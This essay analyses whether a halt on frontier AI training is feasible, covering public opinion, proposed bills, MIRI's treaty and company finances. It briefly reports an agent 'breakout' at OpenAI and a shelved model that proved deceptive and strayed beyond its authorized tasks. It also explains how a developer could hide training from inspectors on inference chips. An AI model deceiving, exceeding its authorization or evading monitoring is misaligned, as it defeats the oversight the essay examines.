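Barnett's rating of company influence as "reversible" looks more plausible after the midterms than it did when *The Closing Window* appeared in June. By November, Leading the Future, which had once seemed likely to decide elections, had a little over $20 million left and had lost its most expensive general election race, and one of its largest donors had stopped giving. Committees need new donations for every election, and donors can quickly change their minds.

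However, the law that allows such spending is hard to change. Super PACs exist because of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, and Campaign Legal Center argues that only overturning that framework would solve the problem. That would take a constitutional amendment or a different majority on the Court. Congress could pass stricter disclosure rules much sooner, but they would only show voters who is paying.

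Andreessen and Horowitz could also refill Leading the Future with two checks, and the companies' growth gives them more reason to do so before the 2028 election. A committee's reputation can change completely in two years, in either direction. Crypto companies apparently won a race in Ohio in 2024, then lost a $64 million race of the same kind there this year.

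## Whether public concern turns into political action

Voters can overrule lobbyists and donors, but usually only on an issue they care about enough to change how they vote. Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and many say it should develop more slowly. Far fewer rank it among the issues that matter most to their vote, and only a small minority seem to have protested or organized because of it. Public pressure can produce a halt only if many more people protest or organize.

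### What Americans think of AI

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults from February and March 2026, found that only 17% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, while 42% expect a negative one. The government has done too little to regulate AI, according to 65% of respondents, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Respondents were more optimistic about medical research, where 57% expected AI to help.

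Most people who use AI heavily also want more regulation. In a June and July survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. So frequent use does not seem to turn many people against regulation. But the center did not ask whether people would give up the AI tools they use now or the better ones they expect.

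Many people also say they want AI to slow down. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In an Ipsos poll covered in TokenFeed's *AI is eating jobs*, more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that the government should regulate AI and that development should slow.

Support for an actual halt depends heavily on the alternative. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. It asked some of them to choose between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, respondents preferred the standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%.

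Yet 82% in the same poll agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Respondents may have thought the standards would ensure this, since the question described them as including guardrails against AI evading human control. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys, so choices between two policies are better evidence. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, which may not represent all voters. The preference for standards over a ban is still believable, because it holds across both parties and a group campaigning for standards had little reason to make the ban look popular.

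Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage on handling the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant advantage for Democrats. The lack of a clear advantage could make it easier to pass a halt, which would probably need votes from both parties, but it also means that neither party has taken much political risk on AI.

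Opinion in other countries is a greater obstacle to a joint halt. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, finds that people in China and Indonesia are among the most excited about AI, while North Americans and Europeans are generally more nervous. China's government does not answer to voters as America's does, and it would also face less public pressure to stop. Americans are the least likely of any nationality surveyed to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31% against a global average of 54%. Some who want AI slowed may therefore doubt that Washington should do it.

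### How AI ranks among other issues

Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds, regardless of which side they take. Just before the midterms, AI was somewhat salient, but much less so than the cost of living. In an AP-NORC survey from October 8–12, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data center construction extremely important to their vote.

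These figures depend on how pollsters ask. People will often include AI if they can call any number of issues important, but if they can choose only three, they will probably pick prices, health care and the war. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters, and 6% included AI or data centers. This measures staffers' beliefs about voters rather than voters' own views, but it may be a better guide to what Congress will do.

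Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. A voter can sincerely believe this and still choose a candidate based entirely on another issue, such as grocery prices.

It is harder to tell whether AI's salience is rising, because pollsters have rarely asked the same question twice. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey in which about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The 35% in AP-NORC's poll suggests that interest in AI has grown since then, but the questions and countries differ. In the two Annenberg surveys, the share of people who had heard at least a moderate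 amount about AI barely changed, from 78% to 76%.

Fear for jobs has a clearer trend. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of US workers who worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year, to 27%. That is a large increase, though most workers still do not have this worry.

An issue can affect policy without being voters' top concern. If 2% of a district's voters switched parties because of AI, the margin between the candidates would change by four points, enough to decide a close race. A survey question about which issues are important cannot identify those voters, because someone who calls AI important may already support the candidate who agrees with them.

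### An experiment with petitions

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct test of whether political messages about AI make people act. The economists surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They registered their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to report only convenient results. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement.

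The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. The balanced one described the future as uncertain and promised some policies of each kind. Participants had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue.

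The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They also offered a choice of three real Change.org petitions that matched the three statements. Among people who had read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition. The table gives the effect of each statement in percentage points, compared with reading no statement.

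| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement persuaded about 67 more people in every 1,000 that politicians should intervene, but did not clearly increase the number willing to sign. The balanced statement also increased support for intervention, but made people less willing to sign.

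Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization. That conclusion is too broad to guide a campaign for a halt, which would not use either of the two statements that reduced mobilization. The experiment also could not detect small effects. Judging by the uncertainty in its other results, a change of less than about 2.5 points would not have been statistically significant, so the pessimistic statement might have mobilized a few people.

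Even saying they would sign a petition was a poor guide to whether people did. About 43% of all participants said they intended to sign, but only around 3% did so on the website, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, which may have reduced the number of signatures. The researchers could not tell which statement the signers had read.

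In the study by Battiston and colleagues, messages about AI tended to weaken people's existing beliefs, whereas political messages often push opposing camps further apart. Optimists who read bad news became more worried about jobs, and pessimists who read good news became less worried. The researchers think this helps explain why parties avoid the subject, since parties look for issues that clearly divide voters. Polarization did increase in a few groups, including people over 65 and workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, whom a labor movement would hope to recruit. But the study compared many groups, and some differences will appear by chance.

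*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a 2026 study that paid participants to interact with an AI system, finds that changing people's minds and getting them to act may require different techniques. A campaign that measures its progress by opinion polls could therefore be persuading people without gaining any political power.

### What the experiment cannot show about a crisis

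Reading three paragraphs by an invented politician changed participants' policy opinions, but the effects had vanished when the researchers questioned 2,991 of them again about two months later. Living through mass layoffs or an AI disaster would be very different. The crisis would stay in the news for months, people would see neighbors lose their jobs, and unions, churches and parties would organize them. People would also know that millions of others were angry, which matters because few want to protest alone.

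The petitions were about jobs and automation, not about halting AI. The survey also took place before AI agents could do much of a programmer's work. So the experiment is good evidence that talking about AI's effects does not mobilize people by itself, but only weak evidence about what people do when they feel those effects.

Trippenbach and colleagues describe how Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of public warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. This supports the view that visible harm attracts attention that expert warnings do not. But people who search for a topic are not necessarily demanding political action, and a parent alarmed by these cases has more reason to want protections for children than a halt to AI training.

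The same paper tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, so they had no obvious reason to report that the most dramatic warning was the least effective. The finding is awkward for advocates of a halt, because the messages most likely to bring people into the movement are about problems that governments could address without one.

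### Whether attention produces good policy

Anton Leicht, who opposes a pause, thinks public attention could make AI policy worse. His *Seductive Salience* argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, politicians attach it to whatever voters are already angry about. If unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI. Whether Congress then acts will depend more on how voters feel about the economy than on how dangerous the models are. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, came to AI after a career of opposing corporate power, and Leicht expects Sanders's proposals to succeed or fail depending on how Americans feel about democratic socialism.

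Leicht accepts that some policies need public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs. Public anger is also good at blocking proposals. A coalition ranging from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction defeated attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Its members' disagreements about what they wanted instead did not matter until someone had to write a law.

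He would keep frontier safety and international treaties away from public attention, because a slightly wrong version of either might do more harm than good. A halt fits this scheme only in part. An angry public might be able to win one, because a halt blocks something. But a halt that rivals can verify needs inspection rules, definitions and exemptions that negotiators, not the public, would have to draft correctly.

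The usual reply is that without public pressure, industry will win and there will be no precise policy. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters pay little attention to an issue, elites and organized interests decide it, and that in the United States this favors rapid AI development. They cite civil rights, climate and gun rights as issues that campaigns put on the political agenda.

Leicht answers that advocates of AI regulation are better funded and better connected than the campaigners who fought the tobacco industry. He wants companies to compromise now, because if they refuse, their opponents will turn to populists whose laws would be much worse for the companies. He admits that delaying public involvement troubles him on democratic grounds, but he thinks elected officials should have until about the next presidential election to produce something voters can judge.

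His plan depends on public pressure more than it first appears to. Companies will compromise to avoid a populist backlash only if they think one is likely, so someone has to keep that threat credible. Campaigners could do this while negotiators prepare a workable text. If the campaign succeeds before the text is ready, politicians may pass whatever is available.

### Opposition to data centers

The clearest case of concern turning into action is the opposition to data centers. In September 2025 the public was evenly split, with 44% in support, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, 48% of them strongly, reports Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. (The 48% is a share of all Americans.)

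Annenberg asked identical questions in two surveys about four months apart, and opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61%. Even among heavy users of AI, it rose from 48% to 60%. Most respondents answered both surveys, so the rise reflects people changing their minds rather than a difference between samples. Respondents' general views of AI hardly changed. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error.

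By August, protesters had rallied in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026). PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* describes residents' complaints about noise, property values, water and electricity bills. Politicians seem to have followed voters. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a Democratic pollster who called the opposition "a bottom up, organic movement".

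Data centers are easier to fight than AI research. Each has a fixed location, neighbors who bear most of the nuisance, and a local or state official who can refuse a permit. Residents can oppose one without a treaty or a theory of superintelligence. They have no comparable local target when a training run takes place in an existing building hundreds of miles away.

These victories do little to halt frontier AI directly. A company that loses a permit in one state can build in another or abroad, and a ban on new buildings blocks those meant for answering customers' questions as well as those meant for training dangerous models. Many opponents would also accept less than a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% preferred banning local data centers to allowing them with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to allowing them with guardrails, which included protections for workers. Still,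 delays across many states could make computing power scarcer and more expensive, and the movement has taught thousands of people how to organize.

### What Washington had done by December 2026

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez brought this opposition to Congress in a bill for a national moratorium on new AI data centers. It has not become law. Leicht puts its chances at practically zero and says even potential supporters defend it only as a way to send a message. Supporters might reply that unpopular ideas become possible because people send that message early.

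Three other proposals are more detailed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law as of December 4.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, but that requirement alone would still let the company train the model and use it internally. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a halt, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties. It is still a discussion draft,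 with one Republican backer.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, only a few months before the date by which Jack Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successors.

The White House has relied on its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). On December 3, it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These commitments could make development safer, but they do not require the companies to slow down.

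Public concern was only one possible cause of these developments, along with the July breakout by OpenAI's agents and company leaders' calls for a slowdown. But voters told pollsters they wanted testing and binding safeguards more than a ban, and the proposals resemble that preference.

In August, Leicht told ChinaTalk that many politicians were still "hiding" from the issue because they did not know which way opinion was moving or what to ask for. He expected them to study the midterm results and decide that they could not face another election having done nothing. The Congress that would have to act meets in January 2027.

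## Whether halting only training would spare the services in use

Voters who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast have not said they would give up the AI they already use. A halt only on training would not require them to, because companies could keep selling access to existing models. MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed plan for such a halt.

### How MIRI's scheme would work

Governments would first have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and place it under monitoring, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Owners of large data centers could leave their chips where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update a register of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips.

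Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a company would have to show them its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the company could use only methods on an approved list. The ban on larger runs would have exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

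The treaty would set a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, on any further training of models that existed before it. Without this cap, a company could keep improving its best model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so governments could not stop people running them, but a large modification would still need many chips.

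The limit on clusters makes the limit on training easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s need around a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a cheat with one hidden cluster of that size would need almost two years to reach 10^24.

Policing training is also much easier than policing use, because training takes far more chips. Scher and colleagues think a data center with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. Nobody could expect the agencies to find every room with the few chips needed to run a model. If a model were already dangerous to run, governments would have to limit use as well as training, which is why MIRI wants the halt to begin before anyone trains such a model.

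### Who would still lose

A halt only on training would let programmers, hospitals and armies keep the models they rely on, and AI companies would keep the revenue from those models. The losses would fall on those who have invested in future models, including shareholders, chipmakers and lenders.

A halt on training could sharply reduce an AI company's value even if its services kept running. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Suppose a halt froze revenue at that rate, its profit margin was 30%, and investors would pay 15 times annual profit for a company that had stopped growing. Anthropic would then be worth about $306 billion. Its shareholders' stakes would be worth about two-thirds less than in May, even though customers would still have the same services.

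### A worked example: OpenAI

A company that stopped training frontier models would no longer pay for that training. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It spent $3.5 billion on serving customers, mostly for inference, and $8.6 billion on research and development, including training. Its operating loss was $9.3 billion, which implies another $2.9 billion of costs such as sales and administration.

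Suppose a training-only halt leaves OpenAI's revenue, inference costs and other costs unchanged. Suppose also that the company cuts research spending by 75% and keeps the rest for safety work, maintenance and better products built on its old models.

OpenAI could cut that much only if it could get out of its contracts for computing power. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from the company's audited accounts. In 2025, $10.6 billion of OpenAI's $19.2 billion in research costs went to Microsoft, most likely for training. The last column of the table assumes that computing made up the same 55% of research costs in 2026, that OpenAI must keep paying for all of it, and that it cuts its other research costs by 75%.

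| Billions of dollars per quarter | Before the halt | After, if OpenAI can cancel computing contracts | After, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Serving customers, mainly inference | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Research and training | 8.6 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Other costs | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Operating loss | 9.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 |

The halt would reduce OpenAI's loss by about two-thirds if it could cancel the contracts and by about a third if it could not. Neither saving would make the company profitable at its early 2026 revenue.

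OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly since then, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter, while its adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). If serving customers still took the same share of revenue and the other costs stayed as in the middle column, the loss after a halt would be only about $1.2 billion a quarter.

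OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, enough to cover losses of that size for years. Without a halt, it expects to use up $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, so it would run out during 2027 unless it raised or borrowed more. A halt would frighten investors away, but OpenAI would also need less of their money.

### Whether the companies would survive

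Anton Leicht accepts that existing chips could probably keep today's AI running, but doubts that the companies and their financing would survive a pause. The strongest evidence for his doubt is the companies' spending commitments. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had committed an estimated $665 billion to cloud providers through 2030, an average of $133 billion a year over five years. At the end of September 2026, its revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year.

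Anthropic has similar obligations, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The research firm Sacra reports that half of this is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September. That is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The company has to pay even if its customers leave, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that this could squeeze its margins if demand slows.

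The argument against Leicht is that lower research spending would make up for the lost growth. Anthropic is a better example of this than OpenAI because it already comes close to breaking even while paying for research. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, and its costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It spent $9.9 billion on computing for training and inference combined. If a third of that went to training, a halt could save it about $3.3 billion a quarter.

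Anthropic could also use chips freed from training to replace some of the computing power it buys at short notice. Nolan reports that the company blamed its loss mainly on these purchases, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic also has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to meet the next year's commitments twice over.

Much depends on prices. Price cuts and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. During a halt, no company could escape a price war by releasing a better model, so customers might get today's AI for little more than it costs to run. But only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, so AI developers could still find many new customers for old models.

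A pause of a few months would probably not ruin either company. Leicht may well be right that they could not pay for everything they have ordered if a halt lasted many years. But a bankrupt AI company could keep its models running, even if its shareholders lost everything. OpenAI's customers pay it more than it spends on serving them, so its creditors would have good reason to keep the service going, as American airlines have kept flying through bankruptcy.

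### Telling training from inference

The same chips can train a model or run one, so inspectors need ways to tell which they are doing. Scher and Thiergart think one of the more promising ways relies on the connections between chips. When many groups of chips train a model together, they have to keep sharing adjustments to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, a full set of adjustments takes up two terabytes, while an answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but allow only a slow connection to the outside, which would be enough for answers but not for adjustments.

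This would need only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would have to visit the chips and keep watch over them. It would also become less effective as researchers found ways to train with less communication. Data centers could also log everything their chips do, so that inspectors could rerun a sample of the work. The inspectors would need a computer that both countries trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A third option is a secure processor attached to each chip to check its work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

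Reinforcement learning makes a training-only halt harder to enforce. A developer has a model attempt thousands of problems, grades the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Making the attempts is inference, so a developer could cheat by spreading that work over chips that seemed to be serving customers, then sending the results as text to a small cluster that adjusted the weights. A slow connection would not stop this, because it can still carry text.

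MIRI's draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, so a developer whose run was too large would clearly be breaking the rules. But inspectors would have to know whether a model was solving a problem for training or for a customer. They might need to look at customers' requests, which companies and users would want to keep private. They would also have to count the model's attempts at problems toward the limit. If attempts used 90% of the computation in a run and inspectors counted only the adjustments to the model, the developer could do ten times as much training as the treaty intended.

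### Progress without larger training runs

Models can also become more useful without changes to their weights. MIRI's draft, for example, does not restrict prompting. Developers can give an old model better tools, let it reason for longer, or have it try again when it fails. If a model solves a problem one time in five, and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of solving the problem at least once. Repeated attempts help most with tasks such as programming, where a test can pick out the right answer, and don't help with problems the model can never solve.

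Developers can also run many copies of a model together. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function scientists are still investigating. According to Sacra, the agents used 210 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Even at $50 per million, Anthropic's price for text written by its Fable 5.1 model, those tokens would cost $10,500. A laboratory could run many more searches like this during a halt on training.

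These gains would make a halt easier to live with, since customers would still see improvements and companies would have something new to sell. But they could also make a model that seemed safe when the treaty began dangerous. Peter Barnett suggests that if dangerous results took a lot of inference, only large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching, could produce them. Governments could then limit how much computation a company used for certain tasks, though this would begin to restrict the services that a training-only halt is supposed to leave alone.

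Continued progress in training methods would be another problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years, and at the faster rate in just over one. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, so its plan forbids more than "training-only" suggests.

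### Updates and growing dependence

Old models need maintenance because their knowledge goes out of date and people find new ways to trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Companies can deal with some of these problems by connecting a model to a search engine or filtering requests, but others require more training.

MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for existing models leaves room for security fixes. The limit is about 2.5% of the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1. Repairs of up to 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, but larger ones would have to wait for American and Chinese inspectors to agree, perhaps while attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Inspectors would also have to add up a model's updates over time, because a company could otherwise make ten large improvements, each just under the limit, and call them all security fixes.

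While training was halted, people would go on building their work around the models they had. A bank could still replace its fraud investigators with AI in the third year of a halt. This would not necessarily create pressure to end the halt, because the bank would depend on the old model and could manage without a better one. But if governments later discovered that the old model was dangerous, they would have to restrict its use after several more years in which people had forgotten how to do the work themselves.

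### Two small tests

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Claude's users kept the models they already had, but the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and other companies kept training. If all the leading laboratories stopped together, each week of delay would probably have a larger effect.

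OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the finished model because, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain, it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. This was a halt on release, since OpenAI had already paid for the training and could use what it had learned in the next model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

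Both decisions suggest that a laboratory can delay a new model for weeks without disrupting its customers. They are much weaker evidence about an open-ended halt, because neither company had to tell its investors that no better model was coming.

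## What past phase-outs of entrenched technologies show

Governments have ended the use of technologies that people relied on far more than most people rely on AI today. In the early 1970s, nearly all American gasoline contained lead. In the 1980s, refrigerators, car air conditioners and circuit-board factories around the world used chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Leaded gasoline and these chemicals have almost disappeared, so entrenchment does not make a halt impossible. But phasing them out took decades, and the reasons it eventually worked matter to anyone hoping to halt AI after it has become entrenched.

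### How quickly countries have given up fuels

The most systematic evidence comes from electricity. Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, searched the records of 105 countries for ten-year periods between 1960 and 2018 in which a country or region generated less electricity from coal, oil or gas. They measured each decline as a share of total electricity supply, so a country that generates a steady 500 terawatt-hours a year and cuts coal from 200 to 100 has a decline of 20%, even though it has halved its coal power. They found 147 declines of more than 5%, including some that governments had only pledged.

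Fast declines happened mostly in small countries. Ten of the 11 declines that exceeded 30% were in countries generating less than 50 TWh a year, such as Denmark. In countries generating more than 1,000 TWh, declines rarely exceeded 10%, although the United States cut coal by 19% between 2008 and 2018. Vinichenko and colleagues explain that a large system has more kinds of power plants, more regions and more political interests, so the same pressure seldom affects all of it at once.

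Rapid growth in demand also slowed declines, because new plants had to cover the growth as well as replace the old fuel. Many of the fastest declines followed the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments worried about their oil supply and switched to coal or nuclear power. The only declines that came mainly from lower demand were unplanned and followed the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Demand for AI is growing much faster than demand for electricity ever did in these countries, which suggests that a halt on use would be harder to achieve. A halt on training alone would not require anyone to replace anything. The study covers only declines that happened or that governments promised, so it shows how fast a phase-out can happen but not how often attempts succeed.

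### Paying the losers

Governments that plan to give up a lot of coal usually compensate those who lose from it. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) found that more than half of the 43 countries with a dated plan to quit coal power had a compensation policy, including every country with both a large coal fleet and an ambitious plan. The payments add up to about $209 billion worldwide, including $66 billion in Germany. Of the traceable money, 65% was for regional development, 23% was for coal companies and only 6% went directly to workers.

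This does not prove that compensation is necessary, since rich countries may be more willing both to quit coal and to pay. Most of these phase-outs are also unfinished, but they give some idea of what governments will spend. Nacke and colleagues found that no country's own funding exceeded 0.1% of its GDP a year. For the United States, that would be a little over $30 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so paying their shareholders a tenth of the companies' combined value would take about six years at this rate.

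### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) became popular in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents because they are nontoxic and do not burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, replied that the science was uncertain. A company spokesman said that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997).

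CFCs were easier to phase out of spray cans than out of other products. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. The alternatives were cheaper, and most American companies had already switched by the time the US government banned nonessential CFC sprays in 1978. European companies kept using CFCs in their sprays.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, but stopped funding research on substitutes soon afterwards. The substitutes cost more, and customers would not pay extra while CFCs were legal. New studies had also lowered estimates of the damage to the ozone layer, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation.

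In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted this, and researchers did not yet know whether CFCs were responsible. Maxwell and Briscoe call the ozone hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". In 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits. CFCs had become a low-profit product, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors. It could sell them at that price only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere.

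In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Proof that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone followed within months, and in 1990 the parties agreed to end production by 2000. Rich countries later brought their deadline forward to the end of 1995.

Developing countries used few CFCs, but their use was growing quickly, and they saw no reason to pay for a problem that others had caused. The parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund to cover these countries' extra costs. It has since given $4.5 billion to 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Trade restrictions on countries that stayed out gave developing countries another reason to join.

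By 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that only 15% of the old uses switched to chemicals like those DuPont had developed. For the other uses, people found a different method, stopped leaks or did without. Electronics companies, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to solder them so that they needed no cleaning. Once users faced a deadline, they found alternatives that the chemical producers had not planned to sell.

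Exemptions lasted where substitutes were poor. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that airliners still carry halon 1301, a related fire-fighting chemical, and that delegates were still discussing it at a treaty meeting in July 2026. American farmers won exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, by arguing that the alternatives would hurt their business, and they kept using it for about a decade after the 2005 deadline.

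Armed forces also depended on these chemicals, to protect vehicles from fire and to clean electronics. The US Defense Department listed where it used them, dropped rules that required them, and worked with NATO and even the Soviet Union on replacements. Andersen and colleagues took part in the phase-out, so their account may be too favorable to their partners. Still, halon production in rich countries ended in 1994, before production of any other chemical under the treaty.

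### Forecasts of ruin

Naam's *The Ozone Layer Success Story* recounts that DuPont warned the CFC phase-out could cost the United States more than $135 billion, and that the head of Pennwalt, another producer, spoke of "economic chaos". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* forecast costs of $44.5–99.4 billion over a decade for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. No chaos followed, though Vogelsberg's *An industry perspective* later put the cost of protecting the ozone layer at several tens of billions of dollars, much of it still to come. These figures may not cover the same things, and all come from companies or opponents of regulation, but the phase-out was clearly affordable even though it cost money.

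Independent estimates erred in both directions. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts of the marginal cost of cutting CFCs with the cost later inferred from market prices. Forecasts from 1986 were much too high for the two most common CFCs and slightly too low for a third, which the electronics industry used. Forecasts from 1988, just after the Montreal Protocol, were too low.

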